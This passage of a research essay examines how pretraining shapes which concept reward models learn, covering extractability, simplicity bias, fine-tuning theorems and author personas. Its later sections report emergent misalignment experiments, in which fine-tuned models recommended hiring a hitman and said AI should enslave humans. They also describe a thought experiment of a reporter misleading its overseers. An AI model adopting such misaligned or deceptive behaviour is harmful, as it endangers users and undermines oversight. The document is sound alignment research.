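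GPT-2 could also succeed on s-only prompts without having learned the target. Results on t-only prompts were mixed, and more evidence against the rival feature did not reliably improve them. In the task about spaces, reward on prompts with both features fell sharply when s-only prompts were common. Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt, which earns high reward when few training prompts have the target feature.

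In the experiment, the reward model only scored sentiment, and the researchers used the true target feature to decide whether positive or negative text should earn the reward. GPT-2 could therefore learn the wrong rule from a correct reward, but the experiment did not test whether the reward model itself had learned the right concept. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, a preference for extractable features could enter both when developers train the reward model and when they use it to fine-tune the language model.

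### Whether extractability causes the choice

Lovering and colleagues say that their correlations do not establish causation. Some other property, such as a rule's complexity, could both lengthen its description and make the model unlikely to adopt it. They suggest training a model on an intermediate task that makes one feature more extractable, then checking whether the model adopts that feature more readily during fine-tuning.

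Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, made this kind of change in artificial data. They generated inputs from two features and amplified one, which made it easier to use without making it more predictive of the label. When both features matched the label 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they could do so even when it was less predictive than the other. So ease of use can cause a network to rely on one feature over another, at least in small networks trained from scratch. The bias grew with the number of layers and was almost absent in purely linear networks. An early lead like the one in the friendliness calculation therefore may not last through full training in a linear classifier, but deeper networks can retain a bias.

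Yang and Park (2026) studied the effect of pretraining itself in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small models on statements about distances and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles, using sets of cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on sets that mixed the two. Accuracy on the mixed sets ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models had similar pretraining losses and most did well on new examples of the kind they had trained on.

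Yang and Park then changed the representations directly. When they included the cities' true coordinates in a model's hidden state during both pretraining and fine-tuning, accuracy on mixed sets rose from 17% to 90%. With shuffled coordinates, it stayed at 17%. In another experiment, they trained two weak models to imitate a strong model's hidden states, which raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the strong model's outputs instead left both at about 7%.

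The representation transfer also worked in Pythia-160M, a small public language model. Its accuracy on questions that required combining two facts rose from 22% to 40%. Holding the model close to its own original hidden states accounted for only a small part of this gain, raising accuracy to 26%.

These experiments show that a model's representation before fine-tuning can make it generalise well or badly. They do not show that relative extractability is the property responsible, because in none of them did two known features both fit the labels. Yang and Park found no single property that predicted the outcome. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could read the answer to the angle task from each model. This correlated with later accuracy on mixed sets at only 0.32. When they limited how much fine-tuning could change the hidden states, the correlation was 0.64. A probe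 of the base model is therefore a poorer predictor when fine-tuning can freely change the representation it measured.

### What the MDL ratio can predict

Lovering and colleagues partly avoid this problem by letting the whole network change while they measure MDL. But the measurement then resembles the behaviour it is supposed to predict. They fine-tune a model on each feature separately to see how fast it learns, then on both together to see which one it uses.

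The overlap is greater for the target in the language experiments. The researchers often could not construct sentences with the target but not the rival, so they estimated MDL(t) by training classifiers to separate examples containing both features from examples containing only the rival. A model must learn the same distinction in the main experiment to stop relying on the rival. The prediction is still informative, since competition between the features could have gone differently, but it does not come from the pretrained representation alone.

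Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several other ways to define a simple or available feature and notes that there is no consensus. They include how well a linear probe reads the feature before training and how few parameters a model needs to learn it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) bases its measure on the network's tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another. Paren expects such measures to agree in most realistic cases. Which features count as simple can still depend on the network. In Paren's experiments, transformers handled noisy labels better than simpler networks but had more trouble learning complex features that predicted the labels well.

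A more practical limitation is that a developer must identify a rival feature before measuring its extractability. Computing MDL requires examples labelled for that feature, and the experiments considered only one target and one rival at a time. Real preference data may contain dozens of rivals, including some the developer has not thought of.

### Reward models and personas

No one appears to have measured and published relative extractability for a reward model, or for a persona in any evaluator. *MultiContrievers* (2024) comes closest, using MDL to measure how easily information such as gender and occupation can be extracted from search-engine retrievers. It also cites earlier work in which the extractability of gender in a language model predicted gender bias in tasks such as classifying biographies.

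Research on reward models has focused on the evidence in the preference data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that limited data cannot separate the true reward from incorrect alternatives, and that reward models learn shallow cues such as keywords and length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes work that attributes reliance on a spurious feature to an average bias towards it and its correlation with the features that should matter. Neither explanation includes a measure of how easily one feature can be extracted from the base model compared with another.

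The GENIES data would allow a first test. If truth is the rival feature (s) and instruction-following is the target (t), the preferred response to an ordinary exam question has both. When a user asks for a wrong answer, the true response is s-only and the false one is t-only. A researcher could measure MDL for truth on ordinary questions, then for instruction-following on an equal mix of requests for right and wrong answers, so that a classifier couldn't succeed by always choosing the false response. If the account is right, base models with a higher ratio of MDL(s) to MDL(t) should produce reward models that reject fewer of the wrong answers users ask for.

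The extractability of a persona would be harder to measure. The researcher would need labels for whether a typical internet author would have written a response, and enough cases where such an author would be wrong to separate the persona from truth. Without these measurements, the 10% accuracy on requests for wrong answers does not show that LLaMA-30B represents truth, or a sincere author, more accessibly than it represents instruction-following. Extractability is supposed to explain that accuracy, so inferring extractability from it would be circular.

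## Simplicity bias when training starts from a pretrained model

If reward models have a simplicity bias, then when the training data fits more than one concept, they will usually learn the one that is simplest for them, whether or not the developers intended it. Predicting which concept they will learn requires a definition of "simplest". Definitions that ignore pretraining work badly for evaluators, because a rule that would be very complicated for an untrained network can be a small adjustment for a pretrained language model.

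### Networks that ignore a useful feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined a feature as simpler when the boundary that separates the two labels needs fewer straight pieces. In one experiment, every image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so a network could predict the label from either half. The trained networks used only the digit. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the vehicles did not change it.

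On artificial data, networks relied only on the simplest feature, even when it was less predictive than the complex ones. Averaging several networks did not correct this because they all had the same bias.

One possible reason is that, under the loss used for reward models, a pair of responses has almost no effect on the weights once the model scores the chosen response well above the other, whichever concept it uses to do so. A reward model that learns the default concept first therefore gets little further pressure to learn the intended one. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes a similar effect in language modelling, where a model can lower its loss by predicting a passage from a familiar phrase or a stylistic cue, even if it has learned nothing about the meaning.

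Some of the preference for simple rules comes from the network's architecture. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) reports that architecture favours functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces them. Pretraining text appears to matter too, because Warstadt and colleagues' RoBERTa models shifted their preference from surface cues towards grammar as the amount of pretraining text grew. If architecture alone determined what counts as simple, base models of the same design would lead to the same default concept whatever their pretraining text.

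### The cost of a rule in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of compression. As in the calculation of MDL, a sender transmits labels to someone who already has the texts. Here, though, the sender first describes a rule for predicting the labels, then sends only the information that the rule leaves out. The total cost in bits is

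$$\text{cost} = \underbrace{L(\text{rule})}_{\text{bits for the rule}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_j \mid x_j)}_{\text{bits for the labels given the rule}},$$

where $p(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that the rule gives to the correct label of example $j$. The sender pays for the rule once but pays for labels on every example. A learner that minimises the total will therefore choose a cheap, rough rule when data are scarce and a more expensive, more accurate one when data are plentiful.

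Suppose that the default concept is truth, the intended concept is instruction-following, and the rule for instruction-following costs 200 bits more. Each rule gives a probability of about 97% to the label it favours, so a label costs about 0.05 bits when the rule is right and 5 bits when it is wrong. On ordinary pairs both rules are right, and their costs are equal. On a request for a wrong answer, only the instruction-following rule is right, which saves about 5 bits. The number of such counterexamples needed to make up for the more expensive rule is

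$$n = \frac{200}{5} = 40.$$

Truth is favored overall when there are fewer than about 40 counterexamples, and instruction-following is favored when there are more. If 1% of the pairs are counterexamples, the developer needs about 4,000 pairs to reach that threshold, and if none are, adding more pairs doesn't help. In a dataset of 650 pairs, the size of the GENIES source datasets, about 6% would have to be counterexamples.

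Noisy labels raise the number considerably. Suppose the labels match the intended concept only 73% of the time, which is how often Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another. If both rules express that level of confidence, the average saving per counterexample is

$$(0.73-0.27)\,\log_2\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 0.66 \text{ bits},$$

and the developer needs about 300 counterexamples instead of 40.

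Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of coloured digits, where the label depended on whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5. Colour was easier to learn than the digit's shape but less reliable. They estimated how complex each rule was from how quickly a network learned it, much as the MDL measure of extractability does, and predicted how much data networks would need to switch from colour to shape. They also added watermarks, which predicted the label better than shape did but were harder to learn, and predicted when networks would switch to those. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

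The watermark result shows that more data can also lead a network away from the intended rule. In preference data, a complicated but reliable trace of how the dataset was made could have the same effect. However, the theory compares rules that use entirely separate features, and real networks moved between features gradually instead of switching all at once.

### Simple relative to the base model

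Encoding 650 labels without a rule takes one bit per label, so a rule can save at most 650 bits. A rule for instruction-following written from scratch would surely take more bits than that, since it would have to include an understanding of English. An ideal compressor would use such a rule only if it already had most of the parts. For an evaluator, the relevant measure of a rule's complexity is therefore the number of bits needed to specify it given the base model.

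Marty and colleagues also remark that a pretrained model has already learned structure from its data, so it needs fewer extra bits to encode the robust rule and fewer examples to adopt it. In the example above, if pretraining cuts the extra bits needed for instruction-following from 200 to 50, about 10 counterexamples are enough. But pretraining can also reduce the bits needed for the default concept. If that raises the difference to 300 bits, the developer needs 60 counterexamples. Marty and colleagues mention only the favourable case, and they tested neither because their networks started from random weights.

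Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured relative simplicity in real language models. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance, and they estimate it for programs that can use a model's weights:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score of } P \text{ on task } T \text{ using weights } \theta \text{ is at least } \delta\}.$$

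The program's size is the compressed size of its own code and any prompts, training examples or added weights it contains. The pretrained weights and standard software libraries do not count toward it.

A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of the pretrained model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The knowledge needed to solve the problems came from pretraining, because the best program the researchers found for the smaller Olmo3-7B reached 67.6% with the pretrained weights and 1.1% with random ones.

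Post-training, which includes instruction tuning, further reduced the program length needed. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 25 million bits to reach its best score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that code can check. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score only slightly. This suggests that a reward model built on an instruction-tuned model might need far fewer disambiguating examples than one built on a pretrained model.

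The post-training data included the training data for both tests, which could explain part of the drop. All the lengths are upper bounds, because a shorter program may exist. IFEval also measures whether a model can follow instructions, not whether it can judge if someone else has. The most important limitation is that an evaluator's default concept depends on the difference in program length between two rules, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not measure any competing rules. Instruction tuning could shorten the program for "sounds like a helpful assistant" by just as much as the program for "follows the instruction".

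### A theorem about two features that fit equally well

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly how pretraining affects the choice between rules that fit the data in a very simple model, the diagonal linear network. In this network, each input feature has its own path through two layers. The first layer multiplies the feature by $w$ and the second by $v$, so the path has weight $wv$. Each feature also has a second path, whose weight is subtracted from the first, so the feature's total weight is $w^+v^+ - w^-v^-$.

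The researchers pretrain the network on one task, replace the second layer with new weights of size $\gamma$, and fine-tune both layers on another task. This resembles making a reward model by replacing the final layer of a language model. They proved that, of all the weights $b_i$ that fit the fine-tuning data exactly, training finds the ones that minimise $\sum_i q_{k_i}(b_i)$, where

$$q_k(b) = \frac{\sqrt{k}}{4}\left(1-\sqrt{1+\frac{4b^2}{k}}+\frac{2b}{\sqrt{k}}\,\text{arcsinh}\frac{2b}{\sqrt{k}}\right),$$

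$$\sqrt{k_i} = 2c(1+\lambda)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(\beta_i/c)^2}\right)+\gamma^2.$$

$\beta_i$ is the feature's weight after pretraining. The constant $c$ is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining, and $\lambda$, between −1 and 1, is higher when the first layer starts out larger relative to the second. (According to the paper's proof, the last term should be $2\gamma^2$, but this makes no difference when $\gamma$ is zero.) A larger pretrained weight increases $k$, which reduces the penalty for reusing features that mattered in pretraining.

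Suppose two features are identical on all the fine-tuning data, and the data require only that $b_1 + b_2 = 1$. The penalty has a slope of

$$q_k'(b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{arcsinh}\frac{2b}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

At the minimum, the two slopes must be equal, since otherwise moving a little weight from one feature to the other would lower the total. So $b_1/\sqrt{k_1} = b_2/\sqrt{k_2}$, and each feature's share is proportional to $\sqrt{k_i}$. With $\lambda = \gamma = 0$, this is

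$$\sqrt{k_i} = 2\left(c+\sqrt{c^2+\beta_i^2}\right).$$

Let the first feature have a pretrained weight of 1 and the second a pretrained weight of 0. The split then depends on $c$:

| Starting scale $c$ | $\sqrt{k}$ of the pretrained feature | $\sqrt{k}$ of the new feature | Share of the pretrained feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.10 | 40 | 50% |
| 1 | 4.83 | 4 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 2.21 | 0.4 | 85% |
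| 0.01 | 2.02 | 0.04 | 98% |

Both features fit the data perfectly, but a network that started pretraining with small weights relies almost entirely on the feature it already used. When the starting weights are large, pretraining changes them relatively little, and the network relies on both features about equally.

The training equations lead to the same result. When fine-tuning begins, feature $i$ has a first-layer weight $W_i$ on both of its paths, with $W_i^2 = c+\sqrt{c^2+\beta_i^2}$, and its second-layer weights are zero. Since the two features are identical on the data, they receive the same error signal throughout training. If $T$ is the total of that signal over time, solving the equations gives

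$$b_i = W_i^2 \sinh(2T).$$

The factor $\sinh(2T)$ is the same for both features, so their shares are proportional to $W_i^2$, which is half of $\sqrt{k_i}$. In the earlier example of friendliness and truth, the first training step also favoured each feature in proportion to the square of its size in the hidden state, and here that early advantage lasts until the end of training.

The sign of the pretrained weight has no effect, because $\beta_i$ appears only as a square. Anguita and colleagues arranged this by giving the positive and negative paths equal weights before fine-tuning, so the network's output starts at zero. In a reward model with a random scoring layer, the labels likewise determine whether a feature counts as good or bad.

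The penalty only chooses among solutions that fit the training data equally well. If the developer adds one example that contains only the pretrained feature and is labeled 0, an exact fit requires $b_1 = 0$ and $b_2 = 1$, regardless of pretraining. One counterexample is therefore enough in this two-feature case, whereas the calculation in bits required 40. A network with more features than training examples would still have many equally good fits for the penalty to choose among.

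### Four ways to reuse pretrained features

When there are many features, the penalty also affects how many the network uses. Anguita and colleagues describe the penalty with two numbers. The first, the $\ell$-order, is 1 when the penalty grows in proportion to a weight's size, which favours using few features, and 2 when it grows with the square, which favours spreading the weight over many. The second, pretraining dependence, ranges from 0, where the penalty does not depend on the pretrained weights, to −1, where doubling a pretrained weight halves the penalty. Anguita and colleagues call training "rich" when the network learns new internal features and "lazy" when it mostly reweights existing ones.

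| Regime | Settings that lead to it | Penalty | Features that fine-tuning favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | $\lambda$ near −1, $\gamma$ near 0 | Close to $\sum \lvert b_i\rvert$ | A few, old or new |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | $c$ near 0, $\lambda$ near 1 | Close to $\sum b_i^2/\lvert\beta_i\rvert$ | Many of the pretrained ones |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Very large $c$ or $\gamma$ | Close to $\sum b_i^2$ | Many, old or new |
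| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Small $c$ and $\gamma$, intermediate $\lambda$ | In between | A few, mostly pretrained |

The two numbers always add up to between 1 and 2, so no setting has both the strongest preference for few features (1) and the strongest dependence on pretraining (−1).

Pretraining still affects exact ties, even in the first regime. When $\gamma$ is zero, the factor $1+\lambda$ multiplies both values of $\sqrt{k}$ and cancels out of the split. The pretrained feature therefore still gets 98% of the weight at $c = 0.01$, however close $\lambda$ is to −1. The penalty $|b_1|+|b_2|$ is the same for every positive split, so a very small remaining term determines the split.

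The regime that favours a few pretrained features is the most natural match for a reward model that adopts a single default concept. Lippl and Lindsey (2023) had already identified this regime, which they call nested feature selection, in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*. When they rescaled the weights of ResNet image networks before fine-tuning, the networks showed signs of it and became more accurate. Vision transformers showed them without rescaling. Language models are usually transformers too, so they may behave the same way, but Lippl and Lindsey did not test them.

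Anguita and colleagues also tested their predictions outside the simple model. They pretrained a ResNet on 98 of the 100 image categories in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of categories. Smaller starting weights in the early layers generally led to better accuracy on new images, in line with the theory. Smaller starting weights in the embedding layer also generally helped a small transformer trained on arithmetic with remainders. These experiments show that starting weights affect generalisation in more realistic networks, but they do not test the predicted split, because neither was set up with two known features that both fit the labels.

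### Keeping spurious features and learning new ones

Resetting the network's output to zero matters more than it may seem. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, analysed the same kind of network in September 2026 but let it keep its pretrained output. In the limit where the two layers are almost perfectly balanced, the main part of the penalty for a weight $b$ is

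- $|b|$ for a new feature,
- 0 for a pretrained feature that keeps its sign,
- $2|b|$ for a pretrained feature whose sign reverses.

In the example with two identical features, a pretrained weight of 1 gives the pretrained feature the entire weight. With a pretrained weight of −1, the penalty is 2 for using that feature and 1 for using the new one, so the new feature gets the entire weight. The network of Anguita and colleagues would give the same result in both cases. Fine-tuned judges may be closer to that network because they keep the layer that predicts words, while reward models with a new scoring layer are closer to the first model.

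Free reuse reduces the amount of data needed when the pretrained features are the right ones. Without label noise, the number of examples that guarantees recovery of the correct weights grows in proportion to

$$s + f_0 + m\log d,$$

apart from a term for the desired confidence. Here $d$ is the number of features, $s$ is the number that matter for the new task, $f_0$ is the number of irrelevant features with pretrained weights, and $m$ is the number of relevant features that are missing or have the wrong sign. Suppose 20 of 10,000 features matter. If pretraining supplied 15 of them with the correct signs and nothing irrelevant, the expression comes to 66. If it supplied none, or supplied all 15 with the wrong signs, the expression comes to 204.

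Spurious features inherited from pretraining are harder to remove when the labels are noisy. This case is more relevant to evaluators because preference labels are noisy. Declèves and colleagues proved that stopping training at the right moment can recover every relevant feature before the network adopts any new irrelevant one. But irrelevant features from pretraining may remain, and collecting more data does not generally remove them, because keeping them does not increase the main part of the penalty. A method that explicitly adds a small penalty for every pretrained feature can eliminate them.

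Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied the opposite problem, where a nonlinear pretrained network has learned every feature the new task requires except one. If the output layer learns much faster than the layer below it, the network can learn the missing feature without damaging the others. The number of examples this takes grows in proportion to the number of inputs to the network and does not depend on how many features the network already has.

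An experiment compared this method with others, using 20 old features, one new feature, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples. Training only the output layer could not produce the new feature. Training both layers at the same speed fitted the training data but distorted the old features and did worse on new data. The proof assumes that pretraining learned the old features perfectly and that all the features point in unrelated directions.

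In this task, no combination of old features fits the labels, so training has to produce the new one. The result shows that fine-tuning can add a missing concept when the labels require it, but gives no reason to expect this with underspecified preference data, which an existing feature may already fit.

### From simple networks to language models

The theorems for diagonal networks take the features as given. Each feature has its own input and path, so its pretrained weight is a single number. A language model has to compute concepts such as truth and instruction-following from the text, and it may represent them in overlapping directions across many layers. It is unclear what corresponds to $\beta_i$ for either concept. Extractability or the variance a feature accounts for might serve as an estimate, but nobody has shown that either fits the formula.

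The theorems also do not explain which text gives a feature a large pretrained weight. In Anguita and colleagues' model, pretraining means learning a numerical target that depends directly on some of the features, whereas a language model learns to predict the next token. The inference that common text produces strongly represented concepts still depends on the evidence about frequency, most of which concerns words and facts.

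Reward model training also differs from what the theory assumes. The theorems for diagonal networks assume squared error and extremely small training steps, and the exact formulas for the penalty describe networks that fit their data perfectly. The pairwise loss for reward models never reaches a minimum on consistently labelled pairs, since a larger difference in scores always lowers it. Developers stop training after one or a few passes through the data, and methods such as LoRA train only a small set of added weights. Any of these differences could change which concept the reward model learns when two concepts fit the data.

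Even if the formula held for language models, its prediction would depend heavily on $c$, and no one has worked out what value $c$ would have for a language model.

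## Author personas as a compact explanation of the labels

The diagonal network gives every feature its own path, but in real text many features come from the same writers. If a language model represents a writer's traits together, as a persona, an evaluator could fit a whole set of labels by rewarding that persona.

### Why predicting text involves modelling its author

Suppose half the pages on a topic come from careful writers, who spell a sentence correctly 90% of the time and get a fact right 90% of the time. The other half come from careless writers, for whom both figures are 50%. The chance that a random fact is right is 70%. After five correctly spelled sentences, Bayes' rule gives

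$$P(\text{careful} \mid \text{five correct}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9^5}{0.5 \times 0.9^5 + 0.5 \times 0.5^5} \approx 0.95,$$

and the chance that the next fact is right rises to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 88%. Spelling helps a model predict accuracy here only because both depend on the writer.

### A helpful writer who fits every training pair

Consider a reward model trained on pairs like these:

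| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Canada? | Ottawa | Toronto |
| Suggest a vegetarian dinner. | Lentil curry | Roast chicken |
| Explain rainbows to a six-year-old. | A simple, friendly explanation | A page of optics |
| Help me apologise to my neighbour. | A polite note | A sarcastic note |

The chosen response always follows the instruction. It is also always the one that a helpful, well-informed writer would be more likely to produce. A reward model could therefore fit the labels by scoring each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as evidence about its author:

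$$r(y) = \log\frac{P(y \mid x, \text{helpful, well-informed writer})}{P(y \mid x, \text{other writers})}.$$

This differs from the likelihood baseline, because a phrase that all writers use equally often scores zero, however probable it is.

The persona could also be the rule that takes the fewest bits to specify. Suppose that, given the base model, separate rules for accuracy, relevance, clarity and politeness take 20 bits each, a rule for instruction-following takes 50, and picking out the helpful writer takes 30. The persona then covers all four rows with 20 fewer bits than instruction-following, the intended concept, and 50 fewer than the four separate rules. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

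Suppose a user asks for a wrong answer to the question about Canada. Suppose also that helpful writers answer "Ottawa" 95% of the time and "Toronto" 1% of the time, while other writers answer "Ottawa" 80% of the time and "Toronto" 10% of the time. Ottawa scores log(0.95/0.80), or 0.17, and Toronto scores log(0.01/0.10), or −2.30. The reward model therefore scores Ottawa about 2.5 points higher, even though the user asked for a wrong answer.

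But this calculation assumes that the request does not change what the writer would say. A helpful person who is asked for a wrong answer would probably give one, so a reward model that fully simulated such a person would rank the pair correctly. Personas can explain this failure only if the model learned something cruder, such as a profile of what helpful people usually write, based on text in which almost nobody asks them to be wrong. Such a profile is hard to distinguish from a list of cues.

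### Predicting what a person would say

Christiano, Cotra and Xu made a related argument in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. Developers use cases where people can tell the answer to train a "reporter" to answer questions about the vault, such as whether the diamond is still there.

Two kinds of reporter would do well in training. One translates the system's internal representation of the vault into an honest answer. The other predicts what a person watching the cameras would conclude and gives that as its answer. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the first reporter answers that the diamond is gone and the second answers that it is safe. The second could be simpler to learn if the system already predicts people well but represents the vault in a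 way that is hard to translate into human terms. It would also fit the labels better than the first whenever the labellers are fooled. This is a worst-case argument and is not based on an experiment.

The argument applies to reward models because their labels also come from people, but it concerns the labeller, whereas the persona explanation concerns a typical author. A reward model that predicted the labeller would accept misconceptions that the labeller shares. It would not reject a wrong answer that the user requested, since a competent labeller would mark that answer as the better one. The 10% accuracy on such requests in GENIES therefore fits a model that predicts an author or uses a cue for truth better than one that simulates a labeller.

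### Truthfulness as a trait of author groups

No source on the web is right about everything, so a model that represents truth in general has to connect true statements from many sources. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style, and that models use these features to group the sources into a truthful persona.

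Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, on true answers to TruthfulQA questions and tested it on 164 other questions from the set that shared no facts with the training questions. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before training and 74% afterwards. Training on false answers instead reduced the figure to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia reduced it to 24%, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain. However, on a separate set of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so some of the improvement may be specific to that dataset.

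In a second experiment, the researchers trained small transformers on two versions of a dataset of equations from invented agents. Each operator in the equations had a true and a false meaning. In one version, some agents used the true meaning of nearly every operator. In the other, each agent used the true meaning of a different few operators. The researchers then introduced new agents but withheld their equations for one operator. When the data contained a truthful group, the model used the true meaning of the missing operator for truthful new agents. Without such a group, it gave false answers for even the most truthful new agents, although it had seen other agents use that operator's true meaning.

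Probes could decode both the true and the false answer from the first model's hidden states, whichever agent was speaking. The model apparently computed both and used the persona to choose between them. If language models do the same, an evaluator could represent the truth and still reward what its favoured author would say. But the model's task was easier than inferring a persona from real text, because a label identified the agent in every equation. Joshi and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether the features behind the truthful persona represent truth itself or only correlate with it.

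### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the idea to AI assistants. They propose that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example raises the weight of characters who would plausibly have given that response. In its strictest form, fine-tuning works like Bayes' rule:

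$$P(\text{persona} \mid x, y) \propto P(\text{persona})\, P(y \mid x, \text{persona}).$$

Marks and colleagues give three reasons why reusing personas would be a simple way to fit the training data. The model can already simulate characters who pursue goals in varied situations. Assistant training consists almost entirely of conversations in which a human-like character could have given the desired response. And deep learning probably favours adapting existing mechanisms over building new ones, much as evolution has adapted the same forelimb bones to many uses. The last reason is an analogy, and they do not measure how simple a persona is compared with any alternative.

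They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the model explains, and consider its strict Bayesian form too strong. In one test, the user's message promises a harmless task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails, then stops before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was continuing the user's words, not the Assistant's. Across variants of the test, its pretrained version usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced text outside the Assistant's turns, or later training may have given Claude preferences that belong to no character.

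Marks and colleagues add that fine-tuning creates some new features, and that more extensive training could create more. Reused features may also be easier to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The main evidence for persona selection comes from models that learn one narrow habit and also change in unrelated ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model gave harmful or malicious answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, up from 0%. For instance, it recommended hiring a hitman and said AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

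Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it. Since the insecure code was identical, Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent makes the difference. Someone who secretly inserts flaws is probably malicious, but there can be harmless reasons to supply them on request, such as teaching a class. The result for requested code underlies a training method called inoculation prompting.

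The effect does not depend on assistant training, since it also appeared in a Qwen model that was only pretrained, at a higher rate than in the instruction-tuned version. That comparison is uncertain because the researchers had to embed the questions in a programming task, where insecure code and malicious answers are hard to separate. Misalignment was also stronger when questions were formatted like the training data, which suggests that the models learned something tied to format as well as a general character.

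In a less sinister example, Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. The persona of a nineteenth-century author explains both behaviors, while a rule about bird names would fit the training data but not explain the answer about states.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for personas inside GPT-4o. This tool breaks a model's activity into features that are each active on few inputs. Of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was active on quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models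 made them behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens such personas because they make the bad answers in the training data more probable, which lowers the loss.

They found the same broad effect when they used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so they infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. This fits the idea that a persona takes few bits to specify given the base model.

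The ten features represent more than one bad character, though. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did lead to factual errors. No fine-tuned model's behavior matched the effects of any single feature. The Assistant may have its own feature, since OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that an "assistant persona" feature weakened more than any other in misaligned models, and that strengthening it brought misalignment below 1%.

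### What the pretrained model and its data contribute

If these personas come from pretraining, they should correspond to text in the pretraining data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) identified features that caused misalignment in four open models and searched a million web documents for text that activated them. Some features responded to villains, domination and abuse, while others responded to irony or mockery on any subject and so look more like styles than characters.

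Fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not reliably cause misalignment. Even after light editing, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, with 32% of answers incoherent. One Gemma model reached 10.4%, with few incoherent answers, when fine-tuned on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the documents, compared with 4.0% when the source was random documents. So the subject matter contributed, but only in a suitable form, such as questions and answers. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of teaching a new one. They did not change the pretraining data, so they cannot say that these documents produced the features.

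Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, produced broad misalignment by fine-tuning on human-written chemistry answers from an online forum. The most downvoted answers had a larger effect, but the most upvoted ones also caused misalignment. Persona selection does not easily explain the effect of the upvoted answers, because a good chemistry answer is poor evidence of a malicious author. Fine-tuning may simply have partly weakened the model's safety training.

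Zhang and colleagues also compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions, question by question. The harmlessness scores correlated at only about 0.3, so the pretrained model's scores accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in the misaligned model's scores. The models' internal responses to the questions before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of it. The pretrained model influences where misalignment appears, but its answers predict this poorly. Zhang and colleagues caution that the persona account may describe a correlation more than a mechanism.

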